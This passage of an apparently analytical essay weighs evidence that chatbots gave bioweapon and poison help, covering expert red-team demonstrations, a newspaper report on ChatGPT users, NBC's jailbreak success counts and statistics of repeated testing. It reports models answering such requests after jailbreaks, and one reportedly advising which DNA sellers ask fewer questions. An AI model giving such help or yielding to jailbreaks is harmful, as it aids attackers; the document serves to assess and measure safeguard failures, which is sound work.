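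The virus in the reporters' jailbreak test had featured in a demonstration three years earlier. In April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. Anthropic had hired him to test Claude, and he was there to brief officials on the risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) says the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause the next pandemic "if assembled correctly". Casagrande called the box a stunt, according to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), whose reporter heard about the briefing from officials who attended it.

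Accounts differ about which chatbot was involved. *Biological weapons from AI?*, a blog post by the chemist Chemjobber (2024), quotes a Bloomberg article in which Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. In that account, Casagrande asked Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA and then assembled the box himself. In The New York Times's account, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help and packed the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) mentions only "an AI chatbot" and attributes the story to Casagrande. Esvelt may have consulted ChatGPT after Claude had suggested the pathogen, in which case the Bloomberg and Times accounts are both incomplete. Nobody appears to have published a transcript that would settle the question.

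The box showed that the pieces were for sale. The DNA was not infectious without technical laboratory work, and none of these accounts mentions anyone attempting that work, which would have been reckless. The claim that the instructions were accurate therefore rests on what experts thought when they read them. The purchase is also weak evidence that a stranger could have bought the same pieces. As Bloomberg explains, some DNA companies check who their customers are, and an MIT professor of Esvelt's standing ought to pass. However, Claude reportedly also advised on which sellers might ask fewer questions.

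The blogger Chemjobber wrote that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak. This goes too far, because DNA made to order for a particular pathogen is much closer to a weapon than a steak is. But Chemjobber has a point, because the box adds little evidence about the chatbot's role. The tubes would have looked the same if the shopping list had come from a library or from Esvelt's memory. They still had a considerable effect on the audience. Bloomberg's reporter describes the early briefings as the start of a very large government effort on biological risk, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October.

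### Claims without a transcript

Some experts have made similar claims without any publicly known transcript. On 13 September 2023, Tristan Harris spoke at a closed-door US Senate forum on AI (Fortune, 2023). Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. He said that engineers had taken Meta's Llama 2 for a "test drive" at his request, and that after some prompting it gave a detailed walkthrough for making anthrax as a biological weapon. *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* attributes this account to two senators who were present and a third person familiar with the forum.

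The claim had thus passed from the engineers to Harris, then to people in the room, and then to a reporter. "After some prompting" might mean a rephrased question or a sophisticated jailbreak, and the person who called the instructions "detailed" is not a microbiologist. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* discusses what it felt like to criticise Meta's model in front of Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. This supports the report of a confrontation, but the instructions remain unverified.

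Zuckerberg disputed the claim on the spot, and the exchange grew testy. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* reports that his quick reply made people in the room laugh, but their laughter is poor evidence of whether Llama 2 wrote the walkthrough. The published text of his opening speech, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), doesn't help either, because he had prepared it before Harris spoke.

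Harris's claim was in one respect easier to check than Relman's, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model. A trusted laboratory could have downloaded the same files, used the engineers' prompts and settings, and reported whether the model produced the answer and whether the answer was any good. Nobody would have had to publish the prompts or the answer.

Two months earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also warned Congress about biological weapons, as Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. He claimed less than Harris did about what existing tools could do. He said they could fill in some of the steps towards a biological attack, but incompletely and unreliably, and that there was a substantial risk that systems would fill in the rest in two or three years. A transcript could support his claim about existing tools, but the value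 of his forecast depends on how Anthropic measured the trend.

### How often, for whom and with what effect

Anthropic's post gives background to that warning. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with its model over six months, using a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public product. Their results therefore describe a setup that ordinary users could not access. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. Anthropic thought the model's help to a bad actor was probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly.

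In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told the Senate that his company wrote several dozen questions covering every stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, and asked the models each one at least ten times because the answers varied. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical questions nearly always. When an expert gives a reporter a single impressive chat, it doesn't show how often the model answers accurately.

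They also help explain why an expert's success may not carry over to a novice. Anthropic points out that causing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information strung together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan has eight steps and that a chatbot describes each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. Someone who asks about each step once gets a fully correct plan with probability

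0.5^8 ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose an expert asks about each step ten times and can recognise a correct answer. The chance of getting at least one correct answer for every step is

(1 − 0.5^10)^8 ≈ 99%

The chatbot is equally reliable for experts and novices, but an expert who picks out the good answers, even without meaning to, can end up with a transcript that almost no novice would have obtained. A novice could ask the same question ten times and follow the most common answer, but this fails wherever the chatbot's usual answer is wrong.

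Expert findings also go out of date. Casagrande's team put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to models that simulated versions from several months or a year earlier. Those models were significantly less able to answer. He thought the same study a year earlier would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that by the year after his study models might truly help with misuse. So a reassuring test of an old model is weak evidence about its successor.

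Casagrande wrote that the red-team study could not determine whether the knowledge in such answers was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library would. Answering that takes a trial with a comparison group, and he called the lack of a large enough one a major shortcoming of the work so far.

Experts can agree that chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers and still disagree about how much those answers add to the overall danger. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots such as Claude have a relatively limited net effect on present biosecurity risk, according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on a later New York Times analysis. Endy and Relman could both be right, because Relman described one conversation and Endy was assessing the whole field.

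A frightening transcript may be the wrong thing for a government to wait for before it acts. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) lists three kinds of evidence that he thinks should trigger a response: someone without advanced biological expertise who used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement; an AI-generated sequence of concern that someone orders from a DNA company or runs through an automated laboratory; and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. He says that a chatbot answering a dangerous biological question is not on the list. Relman and Esvelt could not have supplied the first kind of evidence, however many transcripts they shared, because they already had the expertise.

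## Conversations of real users held by companies and police

Relman and Esvelt tested what chatbots would reveal. A company's logs also contain the conversations of people who weren't testing the chatbot, including some who may have wanted to hurt somebody. These ordinary users' conversations are better evidence of what the public gets from a chatbot than an expert's test is. But outsiders almost never see the logs, and usually hear about them from company employees, the police or a court.

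### The Wall Street Journal's report on ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use poisons and biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

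Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian account of the investigation, describes several of the exchanges. ChatGPT gave instructions to users who asked how to spread pathogens through the air, and to one who wanted to alter the measles virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. Another user asked how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance banned by international treaties, received detailed instructions, and then spoke of intending to kill their parents. Most of the requests were about poisons, according to OpenAI's statistics.

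OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. The company told the newspaper that it trains its models to refuse requests for help hurting people, checks the safety of every model before release, and notifies the authorities when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that a spokesperson called the company's safety measures "significantly stronger" than before.

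This reply describes OpenAI's general practice but barely addresses the reported answers. A model trained to refuse can still sometimes comply. OpenAI also said it could identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information, but banning someone who already has the instructions only prevents further questions. The statement about stronger safeguards may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT would refuse the same requests today.

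Accounts of the investigation give different dates for the conversations. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they took place "since last summer". Mediafax's *WSJ* dates the exchanges about measles and ricin to early 2026, and Захарова (2026), in *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*, a short report from a Russian state outlet, dates them to February. The most likely explanation is that the hundreds of users accumulated after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and that the newspaper's most striking examples came from early 2026.

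The dates matter because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released successors by February 2026. The Decoder recounts that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, since this could block health researchers. This sequence looks bad for OpenAI, but the company may have lowered the rating because better tests had reassured it or because a high rating was inconvenient. If a later model wrote the answers from early 2026, we can't use them to determine which happened.

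### Who saw the conversations

The investigation relied on people with very different knowledge of the logs.

| Claim | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Most requests were about poisons | OpenAI's statistics |
| A high-school biology student could follow some of the answers | OpenAI employees |
| Some answers were "deadly accurate" | Biology and terrorism experts, according to people familiar with the matter |
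| OpenAI did not tell the authorities | People familiar with the matter |
| Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok | People familiar with the matter |

The verdict on accuracy is the most alarming of these claims, and it reached readers indirectly. Pearl quotes the newspaper as reporting that the experts "judged some as deadly accurate, said people familiar with the matter". Those people may have taken part in the review or only read a summary of it. We also don't know who hired the experts, who chose the conversations they read, or how many answers they judged accurate or wrong.

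Herald Business credits the experts with the comparison to a high-school student, but Antena 3 and The Decoder credit OpenAI employees. An employee with no laboratory training can tell whether instructions are easy to read, but probably not whether a teenager could carry them out.

It isn't clear that the reporters saw any logs. Yeniçağ's Turkish account, *Wall Street Journal duyurdu*, says the Journal obtained transcripts and safety reports. The fuller accounts don't mention this, and it would be odd for the Journal to rely on unnamed people for the experts' verdict if it had the transcripts. Yeniçağ also says ChatGPT gave step-by-step instructions to all of the hundreds of users, while The Decoder says only some received them. But the remark about killing parents is specific enough that one of the Journal's sources had probably read that conversation or a close summary of it. The best guess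 is that reporters heard detailed descriptions and may have seen excerpts.

The New York Times had its experts' transcripts and could show them to seven outside specialists. Readers know less about who checked the answers in The Wall Street Journal's report, so it is weaker evidence that the answers were accurate, but it is stronger evidence that the safeguards failed for ordinary users, provided that the conversations were not tests.

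There is little reason to doubt that the exchanges took place. OpenAI had the logs and a strong incentive to correct a false story, but in these accounts it doesn't deny that ChatGPT gave the answers. It also supplied a statistic about what the users had asked for.

There is much less evidence about other companies. Herald Business reports that most chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, are "similarly vulnerable". Antena 3 and Mediafax say only that users asked these chatbots similar questions, which doesn't show how the chatbots answered.

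### Attackers, testers and the merely curious

People familiar with the conversations on Claude, Gemini and Grok could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots' limits. Antena 3 reports this uncertainty only for those three chatbots. Pearl thinks the newspaper strongly implied that the ChatGPT conversations came from real users rather than testers, though he notes that it did not fully explain how the queries came to light.

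Real users have many motives. Since most of the requests were about poisons, the users may have included crime novelists, chemistry students, worried pet owners and people who enjoy getting a chatbot to break its rules. Some may have been considering suicide, in which case the danger was real but unrelated to terrorism. People who jailbreak chatbots as a hobby are especially hard to recognise in a log, because they try to sound as if they want the answer.

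Some chatbot users are also real attackers. The Decoder cites a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot, with jailbreaks where necessary. A request about poison can be serious even if it has no connection to a pandemic. Hamza Chaudhry, who directs national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, told the newspaper that lone attackers with some biological training could use models to help them plan small, targeted attacks and obtain the materials.

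In these accounts, only the user who asked about ricin reportedly declared an intention to kill. The remark could have been a joke or an outburst of anger, but because it came from someone who had just asked for a poison and received instructions, it is a much better reason to worry than the subject of the question alone. To judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, we would need the exact words, the rest of the conversation and anything the company knew about whether the user had obtained materials.

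### What "hundreds" can and cannot tell us

Hundreds of users are a tiny share of ChatGPT's audience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If "hundreds" means 500, that is one in every 1.6 million weekly users. The true share is smaller, because the 500 accumulated over months and far more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week.

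The share of messages is even smaller. Antena 3 reports about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 900 billion a year. If each of the 500 users sent twenty prompts about weapons or poisons in a year, those 10,000 prompts would be about one in 90 million.

These calculations show how rare the detected cases were, but they tell us little about the amount of misuse. Let *N* be the number of accounts the company flagged, *F* the number of those whose users had no harmful purpose, and *d* the share of all users with a harmful purpose whom the company detected. The number of users with a harmful purpose is then

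*M* = (*N* − *F*) / *d*

A report that OpenAI flagged "hundreds" of accounts is consistent with very different numbers of users with a harmful purpose. Suppose the company flagged 500 accounts. If 400 belonged to novelists, students and hobbyists, and the company detected half of the users with a harmful purpose, there were 100 / 0.5 = 200 such users. If only 100 of the flagged accounts were harmless and the company detected 5% of the users with a harmful purpose, there were 400 / 0.05 = 8,000.

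The count may be too low, because the company may have missed most of the misuse. It may also be too high, because many of the people it flagged may have meant no harm. One person can also open several accounts, so there may be fewer people than accounts.

A company can't avoid these errors by making its filters more sensitive. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000 would produce 250,000 false alarms, more than any team of biologists could read. The company has to raise the threshold for flagging, add automated checks, or accept that nobody will review most of the alarms. Each choice changes how many cases the company finds, even if users' behaviour stays the same.

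The people a company detects are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who asks openly for a poison is easier to catch than someone who spreads innocent-looking questions over several accounts, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with the model's maker. Detected users may therefore look clumsy only because clumsy users are easier to catch.

A rising count of dangerous requests is also hard to interpret. Current and former AI company employees and outside specialists told The Wall Street Journal that more users were asking how to kill large numbers of people. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge of such requests after the upgrade to ChatGPT. A more capable chatbot might attract more people with bad intentions, but the count would also rise if the number of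 users grew or the company improved its filters. To separate these explanations, the company would have to run the same filter over conversations from before and after the upgrade and compare the rates per user.

Companies could estimate what they miss by having testers plant harmful-looking conversations from ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitoring team catches. This gives a value for *d*, though only for the disguises the testers think of.

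Another way to estimate the total number of cases is borrowed from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose an automatic filter finds 300 genuine cases, and staff who follow up complaints independently find 200, including 60 that the filter also found. The filter found 60 of the staff's 200 cases, or 30%. If it finds the same share of all cases, the total is about 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. The estimate will be too low if the same careful users escape both methods, which is quite likely.

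A simple random sample works badly for something this rare. If one prompt in 90 million is relevant, a random sample of 20 million prompts, as large as the one in the New York copyright litigation, would contain none about 80% of the time. The company would do better to review many of the conversations that a broad filter flags and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent all conversations.

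Even an accurate count of harmful users would not show how often ChatGPT helped them. If 500 people asked and 20 received usable instructions, the safeguards mostly worked, although 20 failures could still be serious. If 300 received them, the safeguards did little to stop anyone persistent. None of these accounts gives the number of refusals.

### Chat records in criminal cases

Police can sometimes connect a conversation to a known person and to what that person did next, which a company usually can't do from its logs alone. But investigators mostly use chat records to show what a suspect intended, and the quality of the chatbot's answers hardly matters for that. For example, a question about poison may help a prosecutor even if the chatbot refused to answer it.

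In a case in Gujarat, Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 and accuse him of planning to attack crowded areas in major cities with ricin, a poison from castor beans. Inc., citing The Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. That report and the lead investigator's statements to The New York Times are good evidence that he consulted chatbots about the alleged plot.

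These descriptions come from the investigators, though, and cover what he looked for more than what he received. OpenAI's reply that the information was already accessible online is plausible, because ricin is an old and well-documented poison and a doctor can understand the literature better than most people. ChatGPT may still have saved him time or corrected a mistake. A reader would need to see ChatGPT's answers, and evidence of what he did with them, to judge whether he would have got as far without it.

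The doctor might also have turned to another company's chatbot if ChatGPT had refused. Inc. mentions a January investigation in which LBC, a British radio station, found that xAI's Grok could be prompted to give instructions for making the same toxin. This test by journalists isn't evidence about the doctor's own conversations, but it makes it harder to argue that somebody in his position needed any one chatbot.

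The affidavit that cited ChatGPT questions in *United States v. Rinderknecht* is sworn, so it deserves more trust than an anonymous briefing, but the government still chooses which messages to cite. The defence can look for context that changes their meaning and argue about it in court. Newspaper readers cannot do this when officials describe a chat history at a press conference.

Chatbots have also come up in investigations of more conventional violence. Pearl links to coverage of Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University, and says that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given attackers is general advice and encouragement. He also cites a New York Times report that members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practiced a lot, and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl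 argues that a good book on motocross would probably have helped just as much. He is probably right about the basic technique, though readers can't ask a book follow-up questions about a particular motorcycle.

A chatbot that tells an angry person nothing new about weapons may still make an attack more likely by encouraging them, for example by agreeing that the intended victims deserve to die. That effect is harder to measure, because investigators have to work out what the person would have done without the conversation.

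The timing of a conversation can help show whether a chatbot's technical help affected a suspect's plan. If the suspect bought the materials a week before asking the chatbot, the chatbot didn't suggest the purchase. If the suspect changed the plan an hour after receiving an answer, the answer may have caused the change. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct steps, which could have come from any textbook. An unusual error that appears in both the chatbot's answer and the suspect's notes probably came from the chatbot.

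### Why outsiders can rarely check the logs

A server log is strong proof that an exchange took place, but the company decides what the public learns from it, except where a court or the police can compel disclosure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that companies also decide for themselves whether a suspicious conversation leads to a ban, a further review or a call to the authorities.

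Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of an earlier Wall Street Journal report from May 2026, says OpenAI typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. Some employees wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. The number of referrals is low compared with the hundreds of accounts banned, which shows that it depends heavily on where OpenAI sets its threshold and is not a count of dangerous users.

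Users have a real interest in privacy, even though the lawyers' argument also suits the company, since fewer referrals mean fewer embarrassing stories. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they are afraid of committing. Somebody who asked about poison for a novel could come under suspicion if OpenAI gave the conversation to the police or a newspaper. Removing the account name doesn't solve this, because users often mention their own names, employers or relatives in the text. Someone who expects the police to read every disturbing question may also not ask a chatbot for help with violent or suicidal thoughts.

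Users could consent to the release of their own conversations, but the people whose logs matter most have little reason to agree. An attacker would hand over evidence, and an innocent person would attach their name to a question about mass murder. Most volunteers would probably be testers and people with a complaint against the company.

Journalists therefore rely mainly on employees, who have their own reasons for choosing what to reveal. An employee who thinks OpenAI is reckless will remember the ricin conversation better than the many correct refusals, while the company's press office would rather talk about the refusals. Both can be truthful, but a reporter who has spoken to both still doesn't know how common either outcome is unless somebody counts them.

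OpenAI could publish such a count without identifying anyone or repeating any instructions. Readers of the July 2026 report would be much better informed if they knew the period it covered, how many flagged conversations staff reviewed, and how many of those ended in refusal, partial help or full instructions. They would also need to know which models answered and how many conversations the outside experts read. These figures would still come from the company, but they would be specific enough for an auditor or a court to check against the logs.

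## Repeated tests and sessions that cannot be repeated

Outsiders can estimate a chatbot's compliance rate by asking it the same questions many times. This test doesn't measure what real users ask for, and outsiders can't count the dangerous answers in the company's logs.

### The NBC News tests

In October 2025 NBC News published the results of a chatbot test, including some of the counts, which is unusual for a newsroom. Its reporters combined one jailbreak with questions that chatbots normally refuse. They sent their findings to OpenAI but did not publish the jailbreak's wording, because the company appeared not to have fixed the vulnerability in several models. The results varied greatly between models.

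| Model | Result | Attempts stated? | Compatible true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight models | 243 of 250 answered (97.2%) | Yes, for both together | 94% to 99% |
| o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT | 93% answered | No | Unknown |
| GPT-5-mini, a fallback model in ChatGPT | 49% answered | No | Unknown |
| GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 answered | Yes | 0% to 14% |
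| Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | All declined | No | Unknown |

A percentage is hard to use without the number of attempts. The 93% for o4-mini could come from 13 successes in 14 attempts, in which case the true rate might be anywhere from 69% to 99%, or from 930 in 1,000, which would narrow the range to between 91% and 94%. NBC says it obtained hundreds of responses with dangerous instructions, but most of those could have come from the open-weight models.

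Even the best-documented figure, 243 of 250, combines two models. If each model had 125 attempts, one might have answered every time and the other only 118 times. The questions also covered more than weapons (NBC mentions defrauding a bank), so the rate for weapons questions alone may have been higher or lower. A specialist who read ten of the bioweapons answers doubted that they would work as complete instructions. The figures are therefore a much better measure of how often the safeguards failed than of how dangerous the answers were.

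o4-mini did far better in OpenAI's own tests than in NBC's. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes its tests of the models, OpenAI reports that 96% of answers to requests about violent wrongdoing were not unsafe. It also rates both models about as resistant to known jailbreaks as the older o1. These results don't contradict NBC's, because OpenAI averaged over many prompts and NBC reported on one jailbreak that worked. The average matters less to someone who wants a forbidden answer, since they can use the best jailbreak they find.

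### What twenty refusals can show

It is tempting to read GPT-5's 20 refusals as a compliance rate of zero. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with them at 95% confidence, we look for the rate *p* at which 20 refusals in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Even if GPT-5 answered one such question in eight on average, NBC would still have had about a 7% chance of seeing only refusals. When every attempt is refused, the upper limit on the answer rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 200 refusals, the limit is about 1.5%. A tester who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs 299 refusals in a row.

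Twenty attempts are plenty for comparing the two models. If GPT-5 had complied 49% of the time, as GPT-5-mini did, the chance of 20 refusals in 20 attempts would have been about one in 700,000. So NBC had strong evidence that GPT-5 resisted this jailbreak much better than GPT-5-mini did, but only weak evidence that GPT-5 was safe.

Small tests often miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot answers a forbidden question 2% of the time. A test of twenty attempts has a 33% chance of getting at least one answer, and a test of 200 attempts has a 98% chance. If ten newsrooms each try the same chatbot twenty times, about three will have a story. The others are unlikely to publish, so the published reports will make the failure look more common than it is. A single tester can create the same distortion by making fifty attempts and reporting only the most striking answer.

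These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a model answers a question once, it will probably answer the same question again, so ten attempts at one question provide less information than one attempt at each of ten questions. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *m* is the number of attempts per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same question, from 0 (none) to 1 (the outcome is always the same). NBC doesn't say how many different questions it asked. If it asked 25 questions ten times each and the correlation was 0.5, its 250 attempts would give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The range for the open-weight models would widen to roughly 88% to 99%, which would still be a terrible result for the safeguards.

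The same average can also result from two different situations. GPT-5-mini's 49% might mean that it answered every question about half the time, or that it always answered about half of the questions and never the others. Someone who asks one question five times would get at least one answer 97% of the time in the first situation and 49% of the time in the second. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the results for each question separately, with labels such as "poison 3" in place of the question's text.

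### Deciding what counts as an answer

A count also depends on who or what decides whether the model complied. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. The crudest of their several scoring methods searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted the jailbreak as a success if none appeared. A stricter method had another language model judge whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

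One jailbreak method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when scored by the phrase search and in 4 of 150 when scored by the language model. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only reworded the request, neither refusing nor helping. Across all the methods and models, the average success rate was 68.3% when scored by the phrase search and 26.8% when scored by the language model.

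Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. In the basic test, every answer contained a refusal phrase. They then collected 100 answers to each request, at the default temperature of the software they used. For all 50 requests, at least one answer contained no refusal phrase, and for 25 requests, at least one passed the language model's stricter test. A newspaper could accurately report a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100% for the same model and requests.

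The 100% looks worse than it is because it is the share of requests that the model complied with at least once, not the share of answers that complied. The model wrote 5,000 answers to 50 requests, so 50 compliant answers, one per request, would be enough to reach 100%. If all the requests were equally hard, a compliance rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce at least one compliant answer for about half of them.

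The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly marks 0.7% of harmless answers as successes will report at least one success for about half of all requests if it grades 100 harmless answers to each. Some answers in this experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so part of the 50% may come from the judge's errors. A tester who reports the best of many attempts should therefore have a person read the successes, which are usually few enough to check.

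Unequal numbers of attempts can even reverse a ranking. On one model, a jailbreak method led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each method could collect and how one of them searched. NBC's finding that four rival chatbots all declined therefore warrants caution. NBC doesn't report how many times it tried each one, and a chatbot with quite a high compliance rate could still refuse three or four times in a row.

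### Random choices and rounding errors

A reporter who repeats a tester's question may get a refusal even if the tester's account is true. This can happen for many reasons, most commonly random sampling. To measure its effect, Larsen put each request to small open-weight models five times at the same temperature. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of requests still got different outcomes, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. Some of this variation came from inconsistent judgments by the language model that assessed the answers.

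For one of the models, a single test at temperature 1 agreed with the overall verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. This is the wrong comparison for dangerous instructions. If a chatbot refuses a request seventeen times and answers it fully three times, the overall verdict is "refuse". A single test that ended in a refusal would agree with that verdict, but the three full answers would still be a serious failure.

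The variation at temperature 0 is more surprising because no randomness should remain. *The Unseen Variable* recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds that to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

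A chatbot's server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, but not on what they write. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software to keep the order the same, all 1,000 answers to the same prompt were identical.

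Rounding errors are tiny, so they usually change a word only when two candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this effect at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences mattered for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those close to 0 or 1. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word, rounding differences on a busy server might determine which one appears, and the rest of the answer will follow from that word. But rounding is a poor explanation for a full set of instructions from a model that was almost certain to refuse. In ordinary chat apps, random sampling probably matters far more.

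*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns API developers of slightly different outputs from identical requests over time, and provides a seed and a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. The seed is a number that sets the random draws. A tester who saves both can later check whether the fingerprint has changed. If it has, a failed repeat is less surprising.

### Updates, routing, filters and accounts

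The company may have changed the model between two sessions without announcing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes retraining a model, compressing it to make it cheaper to run, and rewriting its hidden instructions among the changes that models in use undergo.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such updates. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each being one provider's API service for one model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first words. These probabilities always fluctuate a little because of rounding, so the researchers reported a change only when the average shifted sharply.

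They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a given endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing within a month of a test. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The team detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which supports the idea that a dated version of an OpenAI model stays the same. But with a combined 6.9 years of tracking, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

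The method also tests only the model behind an API, so it can miss changes to a chat app. In 2025 someone altered the hidden instructions of the Grok chatbot on X three times. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a faulty update for the third. A user who reported a strange answer on one of those days would have been hard to believe a week later.

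Routing can produce a different answer even on the same day. According to NBC News, free users of ChatGPT could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before the product switched them to GPT-5-mini. If one free user tries NBC's jailbreak in the first ten messages and another tries it ten times after reaching the limit, then going by NBC's results, the first can expect few answers or none and the second about five. Both could truthfully say that they had tested ChatGPT. NBC gives the limit for ChatGPT Plus subscribers as 160 messages every three hours, so a reporter with a paid account might never reach GPT-5-mini.

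The name "GPT-5-mini" doesn't identify which model NBC tested either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists two mini models, a fast one and a small version of the "thinking" model, and says the API gives direct access to the small thinking model. NBC doesn't specify which mini model it used, or whether it tested through the app or the API.

Testers who reach a model through another company's service may also get answers from a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a way to catch providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model than the one they bill for. If a provider substitutes the model in 5% of cases, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of never reaching the substitute. Honest providers also use different default settings and hidden instructions without documenting them, so two services that offer the same model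 may give different answers.

Filters added after a report are the most awkward cause of failed repeats, because the report itself prompts them. NBC notes that the major developers routinely update their models to block newly disclosed jailbreaks. If a newspaper contacts the company before repeating the test, it may be testing a model that has already been fixed. It is safer to have a second person repeat the test on the same day, before anyone outside the newsroom knows about it.

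Finally, the result of a repeated test can depend on the account used. If a chatbot has memory, weeks of earlier conversations about virology may lead it to give a user an answer that it would refuse to a stranger. Repeating the test from the original account is therefore the better way to check whether the transcript is plausible. A new account can be used to find out what a stranger would get.

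Repeated testing can also change how the company treats the account. OpenAI told NBC that it might ban a user who repeatedly asks questions that seem designed to cause harm, so later attempts from one account may face stricter treatment than the first. A tester who uses several accounts should record which account made each attempt.

### What a failed repeat means

Suppose a scientist gives a newspaper one transcript in which a chatbot explains something dangerous. A reporter then puts the same question to the same version of the chatbot twenty times, with the same settings, and gets twenty refusals. The lower the true compliance rate, the less surprising those refusals are.

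| True compliance rate | Chance of 20 refusals |
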